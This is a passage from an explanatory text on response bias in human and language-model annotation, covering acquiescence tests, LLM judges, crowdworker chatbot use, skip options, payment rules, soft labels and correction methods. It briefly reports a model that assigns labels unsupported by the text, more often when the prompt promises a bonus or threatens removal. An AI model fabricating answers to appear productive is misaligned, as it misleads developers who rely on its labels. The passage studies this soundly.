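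Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, since both yes and no can express agreement. Braun tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on about 7,600 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question was phrased five ways, for about 38,000 variations per model. The neutral version offered two answers, such as "Valid" or "Void". Another asked "Is this clause valid?", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid.

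In English, the yes-or-no wording made the models answer no more often, the opposite of acquiescence. The number of answers that rejected the first option rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the share of such answers rose from 37% to 63%. Braun cites a survey estimate of around 10% for acquiescence in people. In German and Polish, some models shifted toward yes and others toward no.

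Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word "no" whatever it means, but the results for the "do you disagree" questions don't support this. Answering "no" to these questions means accepting the first option, yet Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model rejected that option in the neutral version. The correct comparison is with the number of times it accepted the option, and by that measure all five models answered "no" too rarely. So the models either leaned toward rejecting whatever option they were asked about or misread the double negative.

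Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each phrasing. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a model will say yes too often. Rewording a question to counteract human yes-saying could make a model's bias worse.

These averages can also hide how unstable individual labels are. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then shuffled the options or asked what the contribution was not. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the largest model was the most stable. For rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable by Li's measure, though an accuracy score would have counted them as correct.

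### Labels without evidence

Newer models can be very good at declining to answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts about a person and asked for the person's occupation, age group, country and gender. The models had to rely on the text alone and could answer "cannot determine". Some texts contained none of this information, as in "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The name in a text belonged either to one of 995 public figures or to nobody in particular.

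Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "cannot determine" every time for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the public figure's occupation in 17% of cases, age in 15% and country in 7%, but never filled in any of these for an invented name. All three models sometimes inferred gender from the name. Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were correct for the public figure. A developer who checked them against an encyclopedia would have approved nearly all of them, although the text might have been about someone else with the same name.

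Incentives made the problem worse for Luna, as they do for people. Its rate for occupation rose from 17% to 29% when the instructions promised a bonus for every specific answer, and to 26% when they warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. Neither the bonus nor the threat of removal was real, so the wording alone had this effect. The other two models' rates hardly changed.

In another part of the study, Wang and Song had models score applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only the applicants' hobbies. For applicants with ordinary names, Claude gave almost everyone a 5, while Gemini averaged 1.08 and Luna 4.70. These look like default answers that differ by model. A developer who used only Gemini would get very consistent scores and might conclude that the applicants were unsuitable.

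### Tied scores and direct comparisons

Developers also use language models as judges to score chatbot replies or choose between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in 67% of the pairs that answered the same prompt.

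Those ties could mean that the judge detected no difference, or that it detected one too small to change the score. To find out, Landesberg showed the same judge 7,000 pairs of replies side by side and asked for A, B or a tie. In 3,662 of these pairs, the judge had earlier given both replies the same score, but their reference scores differed. It now picked a winner in 97.9% of those pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

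Random choices would have been right half the time, so the comparison recovered information that the scores had lost. In terms of the four steps of answering a question, the judge had formed a judgment but lost it when mapping it to a score. Converse's formula for survey answers gives a rough estimate of how much the comparison recovered. If the judge either recognized the better reply or chose at random, it recognized the better reply in 57% of pairs overall, 88% when the gap was large and 33% when it was small, so it would have guessed on most of the closest pairs.

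The judge also picked winners in pairs that may not have had one. The published totals imply that about 520 more pairs were tied on both the judge's scores and the reference. Since the judge called few ties overall, it must have named a winner in at least 60% of these pairs. Asking for a comparison is useful when an annotator can see finer differences than the scale records, but it can produce an arbitrary label when there is no difference to see, even if the annotator is allowed to call a tie.

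"Right" here means agreeing with the reference, which Landesberg calls a proxy for true quality. On similar prompts, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used a reference that cost 16 times as much as the judge, so it may itself have been an automated scorer.

In a stricter test, the judge had to find the best of four replies, and comparing every pair worked less well than scoring. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random pick with scores and 12% with comparisons, while GPT-5 achieved 80% and 69%. These trials had only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5 had achieved just 21% with scores in the main study, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The trials do show that the gain from comparing two replies may not carry over to choosing among several.

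### Why asking again adds little

Running the same model several times and combining the answers is not like hiring several annotators, because the runs differ only by the randomness in how the model generates text. In Chew and colleagues' framework, repetition averages out the situational noise but leaves the annotator's tendency unchanged.

Suppose a model labels one item correctly in 70% of runs and another in 30%. A majority vote of five runs will be right 84% of the time on the first item but only 16% on the second.

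Landesberg averaged five scores for each reply on 500 prompts, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. Yet the judge's accuracy in picking the best of four replies rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the ties were apparently resolved little better than at random. Using different models helps only if their mistakes differ, and the models tested on Colombian law mostly chose the same wrong answers.

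### Model answers in human labels

A language model's errors can also enter a dataset through human annotators. If an annotator pastes an item into a chatbot and submits its answer, that answer is recorded as a human's, and several annotators who do this may submit the same mistake.

In the latest measurement, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms. Its detection methods flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With so few participants, the true rate on Prolific could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts.

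Other estimates fall in between. In 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize texts. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using one for open-ended questions. Asking workers not to use one is only partly effective. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 24% of workers in one study did so anyway.

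Software that completes whole surveys without a person seems to be much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, detected it in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, political scientist Sean Westwood, a critic, points out that outsiders can't test the detector.

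Most of these figures concern surveys and written answers. Copying an item into a chatbot takes longer than clicking a label at random, so the rate of chatbot use may be lower in simple labeling tasks. It may be higher when annotators have to read two long replies or explain their choice. Paid trainers of commercial models also use chatbots. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing so.

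Majority voting gives little protection once many annotators submit a language model's answers as their own. If three annotators label each item, and each independently has an 8% chance of submitting the same model's answer, at least two will do so on about 2% of items, and the model's answer will win the vote. This rises to 26% of items if the chance is one in three, and to 93% if it is 83.7%. If the developer then uses these "human" labels to check that model's own labeling, some of the measured agreement will come from comparing the model's answers with other answers from the same model.

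## Letting annotators decline, tie or state their confidence

An annotator who can say "I don't know" leaves a gap in the dataset instead of a wrong label. The three invented annotators each don't know the answer for 20% of 1,000 items. If their ignorance is independent and they have to answer, majority voting leaves 28 or 52 wrong labels, depending on how they guess. If they all declined honestly, every recorded answer would be right, and only the 8 items that none of them knew would lack a label (0.2³ = 0.008). If they are all ignorant of the same items, having to answer leaves 100 wrong labels, while declining honestly leaves 200 items with no label. The developer then has more work to do but knows which items need it.

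Real annotators do not always decline the items they would have to guess on and answer the rest. They may not notice that they are guessing, they may decline items they could answer to save effort, or they may keep guessing because it pays better.

### What each option records

| Option | What the dataset gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Nothing, unless the platform logs who skipped the item | Somebody else has to label the item |
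| "Don't know" | A record that this annotator had no answer | Any hunch the annotator had |
| "Unsure" box beside a label | A best guess with a warning attached | The guess may still be a default answer |
| Confidence rating | A best guess and a degree of doubt | An extra judgment for every item |
| Tie | A judgment that neither of two replies is better | Fewer decisive votes |
| Referral to an expert | A label from someone more likely to know | The expert's fee and a delay |

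Survey researchers disagree about whether a "don't know" option filters out empty answers or invites people to stop thinking. An "unsure" box partly avoids this dispute because the annotator still has to choose a label. The developer keeps any correct guesses, which a "don't know" button would lose, and can decide later how much to trust the doubtful labels as a group. The "unsure" mark is useful only if it stays attached to the label, as with the notes that Google's contractors had to add to their ratings.

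Confidence ratings carry more information, but people are poor at expressing their uncertainty in numbers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite psychological research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when giving numerical ranges. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, prefer a few worded levels, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", for a similar reason.

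Annotators who state their confidence in words each decide for themselves what counts as sure. One may be right on 95% of the items they mark "absolutely sure" and another on only 75%. A developer can measure this difference on items with known answers and weight each person's ratings accordingly.

Referring items to experts saves money when laypeople recognize which items they can't judge. Suppose a layperson charges 10 cents per item and an expert $2. Having the expert label all 1,000 items costs $2,000. If laypeople go first and pass on the 200 items they can't judge, the total is $500, including their pay for those 200. If they pass on only 30 of the 200, the total falls to $160, but the dataset contains 170 guesses. A language model can also do the first round. In a satellite image project that Beck summarizes, combining people with a language model reduced the need for experts, especially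 when the researchers used the model's statements of uncertainty.

### How often annotators use the option

The main experiment on "don't know" options in labeling is *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), the hate speech study used earlier as a check on *Annotation Sensitivity*. It examined how the structure of a task affects its labels. According to slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, 1,007 people on Prolific each labeled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The study tested three layouts, each with and without a "don't know" option.

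According to Eckman and colleagues, half of the annotators had a "don't know" option, "fewer than three percent chose it", and the overall distribution of labels did not change. The quoted phrase seems to mean 3% of annotators but could mean 3% of answers. Either way, fewer than 3% of the labels were "don't know", because every annotator labeled the same number of tweets (20).

The unchanged distribution adds little to this, because removing 3% of the answers can shift any label's share by only about 3 percentage points, even if all the missing answers would have gone to that label.

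Eckman and colleagues take this result, together with a study of text annotation, as preliminary evidence that such options provide helpful information and don't encourage satisficing. But Beck, the experiment's lead author, wrote in 2025 that the value of a "don't know" option remains unclear. The low rate shows that few people used the option to escape work, at least in a task of only 20 tweets, but not that the few "don't know" answers were informative.

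In *CrossRE*, a text study by Bassignana and Plank (2022), annotators labeled how two named things in a sentence are related, for example that a person founded a company, using 17 types of relation. They had an "uncertainty" box beside the label and a separate box for marking sentences whose grammar allowed more than one reading. After several rounds of work on the guidelines, one annotator with a linguistics degree labeled most of the dataset over about five months.

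| Genre | Relations | Marked uncertain | Marked as ambiguous grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 871 | 6 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Politics | 3,949 | 17 (0.4%) | 32 (0.8%) |
| Natural science | 3,088 | 126 (4.1%) | 20 (0.6%) |
| Music | 4,690 | 23 (0.5%) | 169 (3.6%) |
| Literature | 3,527 | 37 (1.0%) | 31 (0.9%) |
| Artificial intelligence | 2,483 | 238 (9.6%) | 25 (1.0%) |

The linguist marked only 2.4% of all relations as uncertain, but 81% of those were in the two technical genres. Most of the ambiguous grammar was in texts about music, where the linguist was seldom uncertain. The two boxes therefore recorded different problems. An AI researcher could probably settle many of the 238 uncertain relations in the AI texts, but even an expert would need more context to tell what an ambiguous sentence meant.

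Eckman and colleagues add that the model also struggled in the genres with more uncertain labels. This doesn't establish that doubtful labels caused the difficulty. Over 90% of the labels in the AI texts carried no flag, and technical vocabulary could be hard for a linguist and a model independently. Both technical genres also contain more relations that fit none of the specific types. The flags are easy to collect and hint at where a model will perform poorly, but they come from one person, and an annotator with a physics degree would have flagged different labels.

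People used "unsure" more freely in the digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues. The researchers took about 3,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and about 2,500 images that a model had made by blending two digits, deliberately including many difficult ones. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The 480 annotators came from Prolific, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who misread one of three clear digits hidden in the task. Each image received about six sets of answers.

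On average, 14% of the annotators who saw a handwritten image were unsure about at least one digit, compared with 42% of those who saw an artificial image. The rates per question were only 2.5% and 7.6%, because some digits are easy to rule out, such as 0 when the image shows a badly written 4. A report of how often annotators were unsure should therefore state whether it counts annotators or questions.

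### Rare doubt or silent guessing?

Annotators who are offered a "don't know" option but hardly ever choose it may seldom need to guess, in which case forcing an answer would have done little harm. Alternatively, they may be guessing despite the option, so adding it did little good. The overall distribution of labels can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because someone who ignores the option gives the same labels with it as without it.

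Annotators used these options more often in the digit study and in the comparisons of chatbot replies, where they declined to pick a winner about 30% of the time. Tweets may be a special case because whether a tweet is offensive is partly a matter of opinion, and survey respondents are less ready to admit ignorance about opinions than about facts.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to plant items that nobody can answer, such as a photograph blurred beyond recognition or a comment with its decisive words removed. This is the labeling equivalent of asking about a law that doesn't exist, and Wang and Song did much the same to language models. If annotators decline only items they don't know, then

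share of items they don't know = share of real items they decline / share of planted items they decline

If annotators decline 3% of the real items and 90 of 100 planted unanswerable items, they don't know the answer to roughly 3.3% of the real ones, and forced guessing is rare. If they decline only 15 of the planted items, they don't know the answer to roughly 20% of the real ones and are guessing on most of those. The 20% may be too low, since a blurred photograph is more obviously unanswerable than a comment that only seems clear.

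Repeating items after a delay can also reveal guessing. Annotators who guess evenly between two labels will contradict themselves on about half of the items they don't know. But consistent answers don't rule out guessing, because an annotator who always defaults to the same label will repeat it.

A developer can also change the pay to test whether annotators are guessing. If paying for honest skips raises the skip rate from 3% to 15% and the remaining answers become more accurate, annotators had been guessing. If the skip rate rises but accuracy stays the same, they are probably skipping items they could have answered.

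### Paying for honest skips

On the hypothetical platform described earlier, guessing paid better than skipping. Paying equally for labels and skips would remove the reason to guess, but then an annotator could earn full pay by skipping everything. Shah and Zhou looked for a payment rule under which annotators expect to earn the most by answering when their confidence is above a chosen threshold T and skipping when it is below.

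Under their rule, payment depends only on a few questions with known answers, hidden among the others. Each correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. In their example, T is 50% and there are three hidden questions. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents, hence the name "double or nothing".

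Suppose the reward has reached 20 cents. Skipping the next hidden question keeps it at 20. An annotator who answers with confidence p gets 40 cents with probability p and nothing otherwise. That averages 40p cents, which is more than 20 only if p is above 50%. The annotator doesn't know which questions count, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

A threshold of 50% is too low for yes-or-no questions, because annotators always think their preferred answer is at least 50% likely to be correct. With T at 75%, each correct answer multiplies the reward by 4/3, so it rises from 33.75 cents to 45, 60 and then 80 cents. The table shows the choice for an annotator who has reached 60 cents.

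| Confidence in the answer | Reward after skipping | Average reward after answering |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 cents | 48 cents |
| 70% | 60 cents | 56 cents |
| 75% | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| 80% | 60 cents | 64 cents |
| 95% | 60 cents | 76 cents |

Losing everything for one mistake seems harsh, and a payment rule can encourage honesty without it. Shah and Zhou describe an additive rule under which annotators also maximize their expected pay by skipping questions when their confidence is below the threshold. With the same maximum and threshold, it would pay 26.7 cents for each correct answer to a hidden question, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for an error. The two rules differ in what they pay to people who do no work.

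| Behavior on the three hidden yes-or-no questions | Average pay, double or nothing | Average pay, additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all three correctly | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Answers all three with 90% accuracy | 58 cents | 72 cents |
| Skips all three | 34 cents | 60 cents |
| Guesses all three at random | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplying rule is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted hidden question wrong. Among all rules that reward honest skipping, it pays the least to random guessers. But even a careful annotator with 90% accuracy who answers all three questions has a 27% chance of losing the whole bonus, and a single mistake in the answer key would take the bonus from everyone who answered that question correctly.

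The proof assumes that annotators know their own confidence and want to maximize their average pay. Overconfident people will answer too often, and people who hate losing money will skip too often. Shah and Zhou reply that aversion to losses is a small concern for workers who do many low-paying tasks, since gains and losses average out over a day. The rule also needs questions with one correct answer, so developers can't use it to find out who really holds an opinion about a tweet. It also pays honest people less if they happen to get harder hidden questions, an unfairness that Beck sees in performance bonuses generally.

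Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, from recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs to transcribing speech. Each task had three versions, with 35 workers each. The first paid a fixed amount per correct answer and had no skip option, the second had a skip option and used the double-or-nothing rule, and the third asked workers for their level of confidence and used a related payment rule. In the second and third versions, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and total pay was similar or lower. Answers with higher stated confidence were also more often correct.

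Workers may have made fewer errors on the questions they attempted only because they skipped the hard ones. To account for this, Shah and Zhou drew random groups of 3 to 11 workers from the five multiple-choice tasks and scored each group's majority vote on every question. In most cases the skip version still had fewer errors than the fixed-pay version, often at most half as many.

The experiments changed the skip option and the payment rule together, so they can't show how much each contributed. Workers also had only brief experience with the payment rule. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and don't expect that moderately different amounts of money would have changed them much. The warning about losing the bonus may have made people careful more than any calculation of odds did. Of four other studies on performance pay that Beck cites, one found that bonuses improved data quality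 and three did not.

### Training with unsure items

The easiest way for a developer to handle items that annotators mark as unsure is to drop them. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the annotator didn't know the answer for 200 of the 250 sarcastic ones and labeled those 200 as attacks. If the annotator declines them instead and the developer drops them, the training data improves, because the 50 sarcastic comments that remain all have correct labels.

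Letting annotators decline can still introduce a bias of its own. If an annotator declines 110 of the 125 sarcastic attacks but only 90 of the 125 harmless sarcastic comments, 50 comments remain, of which 15 are attacks. Even though all 50 are labeled correctly, a model trained on them learns that 30% of sarcastic comments are attacks, when the true share is 50%.

Dropping unsure items from the test set does more harm. The table compares two invented models. Model X is right on 98% of the plain comments and 60% of the sarcastic ones, while Model Y is right on 96% and 80%.

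| | All 1,000 comments | After dropping the 200 unsure ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Model Y | 92.0% | 95.0% |

Both scores rise, and the worse model now scores higher than the better one. The table assumes that each model does as well on the sarcastic comments that stay in the test set as on those that are removed. If the remaining ones are easier, the scores would be inflated even more. Money for experts is therefore best spent on the test set, where they can label the items that other annotators declined.

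Expert relabeling is also the best option for training items that have an answer the annotator didn't know enough to find. A cheaper option is to train a model on the confident labels and have it label the rest, but the model will be least reliable on the kinds of items missing from its training data.

When the item itself is unclear, a soft label may describe it better than any single answer. A soft label gives each possible answer k a probability q(k), and training minimizes

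−Σ q(k) × log p(k)

where p(k) is the model's own probability and the sum runs over all the answers. The result is smallest when p equals q, so a label of 70% "attack" teaches the model to say 70%. For the digits, Pavlovic and colleagues gave each "yes" a weight of 1 and each "unsure" a weight of 0.5, then scaled each annotator's weights to add up to 1. Someone who says yes to 4 and is unsure about 9 contributes 67% to 4 and 33% to 9. If four other annotators see only a 4 and one more agrees with the doubter, the average over all six is 89% for 4 and 11% for 9.

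They trained three small neural networks on these soft labels and, separately, on the same annotators' majority answers. This comparison separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of new labels correcting old mistakes. Earlier studies had credited soft labels with both. The new majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the artificial ones.

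On images where annotators had disagreed, soft labels raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points for the handwritten digits and by 4.4 to 6.3 for the artificial ones. The model's probabilities improved more. The researchers measured how far these were from the annotators' own distribution using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. For the best of the three networks, soft labels cut the divergence from 1.66 to 0.67 on disputed handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 on disputed artificial ones. Some of that gain comes from the test itself, because the researchers scored the models against soft labels made in the same way as those used for training.

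The study provides less evidence about the "unsure" button itself, because every annotator had it and there was no comparison without it. The researchers also tried counting "unsure" as a full "yes" instead of half, and the results were almost the same. On disputed handwritten digits, the best network scored 77.2% with the full weight and 76.6% with the half weight. Most of the benefit probably came from keeping several answers per image instead of one, and little from distinguishing "unsure" from "yes".

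A soft label is a poor choice when the annotator lacks the knowledge to judge. Labeling a cardiology answer 50% likely to be accurate because a layperson couldn't judge it would teach a model to be unsure about something cardiologists know.

The remaining option is to treat "unsure" as a class and train the model to predict it. The model can then send a person any new items that resemble the ones annotators found difficult. Which items it sends depends on who labeled the training data. A model trained on the linguist's "unsure" labels would send texts about AI to a person, even when an AI researcher would find them easy to label.

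### Uncertain labels in chest X-rays

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared most of these treatments using a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, labeled for 14 findings. The uncertain labels came from a program rather than from annotators. It marked a finding as uncertain when the radiologist's written report was hedged ("may represent mild edema") or ambiguous ("heart size is stable"). For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of the training examples were uncertain and only 6.8% were positive, so the treatment of uncertain labels could matter a great deal.

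The researchers trained the same kind of network under five policies and tested each network on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labeled from the images. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Fluid in the lungs (edema) | Fluid around the lungs |
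|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the label | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Count as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Count as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Relabel with a model | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Separate class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Averaged over the five findings, the policies score nearly the same, from 0.889 to 0.895. The difference between the best and worst policy was statistically significant for only two findings. Counting "uncertain" as positive worked best for atelectasis. Treating it as a separate class worked best for an enlarged heart, and ignoring the label worked worst. With 200 test cases, smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

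Irvin and colleagues explain the two clear results by what radiologists meant. "Possible atelectasis" usually described what the radiologist thought was there, so counting it as positive was mostly correct. Uncertain reports about the heart were mostly borderline cases, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so ignoring them removed the examples a model needs to learn where the border lies. Reports also often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the program recorded as uncertain for both. The radiologists who checked the images often settled on atelectasis, which may be why counting "uncertain" as positive scored lowest for consolidation, though that difference was not significant.

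Counting every uncertain case as positive works like defaulting to B when unsure, so it can raise the model's probabilities without changing how the model ranks patients. The area under the curve depends only on the ranking, so a hospital that used such a model with a fixed cutoff might get many more false alarms than it would expect from the score. *Chest X-Rays Image Classification from beta-Variational Autoencoders Latent Features* (2021) describes a later, less extreme policy that replaces each uncertain label with a random value above 0.5, so that the model learns "probably present" instead of "present".

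The radiologists who labeled the test images had better label options than the program did. For each finding they could choose "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". These options record both doubt and the direction in which the person leans, without an extra click, and they would have distinguished "possible atelectasis" from a report that said nothing useful about the heart.

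## Finding and correcting response bias in collected labels

After collecting labels, a developer can no longer let annotators decline to answer, and any guesses look like every other label. To find these guesses, the developer can ask some questions again, compare answers with known correct ones, or examine how the annotators worked.

### What each test detects

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
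| Show an item again later | Coin flips and slips | A default answer or misreading that the annotator repeats |
| Show it again with the options reversed | A habit of choosing the first or last option | A preference for one label wherever it appears |
| Ask the opposite question | Yes-saying and no-saying | A misreading that affects both versions |
| Add items with known answers | Wrong labels of any kind, and their direction | Errors on kinds of item not among the known ones, and mistakes in the answer key |
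| Compare how often annotators use each label | One person who leans further than the rest | A lean that everybody shares |
| Record the time per item | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the item | Slow guesses and honest misreadings |

The first three tests detect inconsistency, so an annotator who consistently misunderstands the task passes all of them. In the fact-checking illustration by Chew and colleagues, one annotator labels the true claim about vitamin D false on both trials. In the emissions experiment, someone who misunderstood a definition would probably accept the same wrong value again, however the developer arranged the buttons.

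Questions meant as opposites have to be real opposites. An annotator who answers yes to both "Does this comment contain a personal attack?" and "Is this comment free of personal attacks?" has contradicted themselves. "Is this comment acceptable?" would be a poor second question, because an annotator could consistently answer no to both questions about spam that attacks no one.

Annotators' label frequencies are comparable only if each annotator receives many items, assigned at random. Suppose annotators mark 15% of comments as attacks on average. Over 500 comments, a typical annotator's rate would vary by chance between about 12% and 18%, so someone at 30% clearly differs from the others. Over 20 comments, about one in 15 typical annotators would reach 30% by chance.

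### One hundred items with the options reversed

Suppose an annotator labels 100 comments as "attack" or "harmless", with the "attack" option on the left. A week later, the annotator labels the same comments again in a different order, with "harmless" on the left.

| Answers in the two rounds | Comments |
|---|---|
| Same label both times | 70 |
| Left option both times | 24 |
| Right option both times | 6 |

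Some of these pairs are probably coin flips, so 70 and 30 are not reliable counts of the answers that followed the content and the position, respectively. An annotator who flips a coin in each round will give the same label twice on half of the items, choose left twice on a quarter and right twice on a quarter.

Assume that this annotator either follows the content, always chooses left or flips a coin. Only coin flips can then produce the 6 pairs on the right, so the annotator flipped coins on about 4 × 6 = 24 comments. Those flips also account for 6 of the pairs on the left and 12 of the matching labels, which leaves

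left habit: 24 − 6 = 18 comments

content: 70 − 12 = 58 comments

The habit of choosing left is unlikely to be due to chance. Without such a habit, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in about one in 700 such tests.

If attacks and harmless comments are equally common and the 58 answers are all correct, the first round contains about 21 wrong labels (half of the 18 and half of the 24). If the developer keeps only the 70 comments with matching labels, about 6 of those labels will still be wrong, from coin flips that happened to agree. The developer can send the other 30 comments to someone else.

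However, some of the 58 answers may be wrong. An annotator who marks every unclear comment as an attack will do so in both orders, and the test will count those answers as following the content. The annotator may also remember some answers from the first round and so appear more consistent than they are.

### Response times

Beck and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on the emissions tables. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04). Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

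Their regression, which divides participants into quarters by total time and controls for demographics and attitudes to AI, gives a somewhat different result. According to the coefficients in Beck's dissertation, each of the three slower quarters had about 1.3 times the fastest quarter's odds of judging a table correctly. At an average accuracy of about two thirds, that is a difference of roughly 6 percentage points. The slower quarters also had a little over half the fastest quarter's odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, though they rejected more correct ones.

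The three slower quarters hardly differed in accuracy, so rushing did some harm, but taking more time beyond a certain point didn't help. A correlation can easily miss this pattern because it measures a straight-line relationship and a few people who leave a screen open can distort it.

The time people take also depends on the item and on practice. Participants took 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on the rest. Excluding the two tables with by far the lowest accuracy, accuracy was slightly lower on the tables that took longer, presumably because those were harder. A developer who deleted all quick answers would therefore lose many good labels for easy items. It is safer to delete only answers given too fast for anyone to have read the item, and to check other very fast workers on items whose correct labels are known.

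Timing can also help during collection. Eckman and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which a prompt to slow down made hasty respondents take longer without causing more of them to quit. They caution that recording detailed behavior, such as mouse movements, raises privacy concerns.

### Known answers and bonuses

Items with known answers are the only test in the table that compares labels with the truth. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose such items for chatbot comparisons and tie annotators' pay to them. They recommend items that have a clear answer and look like the other items in the task.

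Their theory suggests that a bonus makes annotators harder to assess. In an ordinary statistical test, each additional question makes a wrong verdict much rarer. But annotators who know that the test has become more reliable can reduce their effort until they are just good enough to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result may then fall only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

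where n is the number of known items. Going from 25 to 100 items would reduce the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

In one experiment, 90 Prolific workers chose the safer of two chatbot replies for each of nine prompts. Two of the nine items had known answers, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. These two items looked like the others for 45 workers, but for the other 45, the prompts for these two items also contained an instruction to pick a particular reply. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven items.

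| Known items | Workers who got both right | Workers who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of item separated better annotators from worse ones. The gap was 4 points wider for the items that looked like the others, but with 45 people per version and seven scored items each, that difference could easily be chance. One of the instructed items, as printed in the paper, required workers to pick a reply on how to humiliate a former partner, so anyone who followed the general instruction to choose the safer reply failed it.

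The experiment shows that items with known answers can identify careful annotators. Every worker could earn the bonus, so the experiment does not show whether paying for correct answers makes people careful. In the emissions experiment, the bonus made no meaningful difference.

Liu and colleagues' method of choosing known items is not well suited to finding response bias. They use the pairs that a reward model ranks with the most confidence, and those tend to be easy, whereas annotators use default answers when they are unsure. Someone who picks the longer reply whenever they can't decide could pass every check. If the reward model has learned to prefer longer replies, some checks may even reward that habit. It would be better to include items that experts can settle but many annotators find hard, such as sarcastic comments whose meaning becomes clear from the rest of the thread.

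### Correcting the loss

Known items also make it possible to correct for a bias during training. Suppose that annotators labeled 20 of 100 known A items as B, and all the known B items correctly. The developer can put these rates in a table, known as a noise transition matrix. (Dawid-Skene estimates a similar table for each annotator without known answers.)

| Correct class | Labeled A | Labeled B |
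|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 0% | 100% |

*Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) lists two ways to use a known table: giving examples different weights, and forward correction. In forward correction, the model outputs p, its probability that the item is truly B. Training then uses the table to convert p into the probability that an annotator would have labeled the item B:

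P(label is B) = 0.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 0.2 + 0.8p

The loss compares this converted probability with the recorded label. It is −log(0.2 + 0.8p) for an item labeled B and −log(0.8 − 0.8p) for an item labeled A.

With ordinary training, a model learned a 52% probability of attack (B) for comments whose true probability was 40%, because 52% of their labels were B. The corrected loss is lowest when the converted probability, not p itself, matches that share:

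0.2 + 0.8p = 0.52, so p = 0.40

The model now classifies the comments as harmless. The same step recovers the true probability for any other group, so the model again predicts B only when the true probability is above 0.5, rather than 0.375. Unlike a higher cutoff, forward correction also fixes the model's probabilities.

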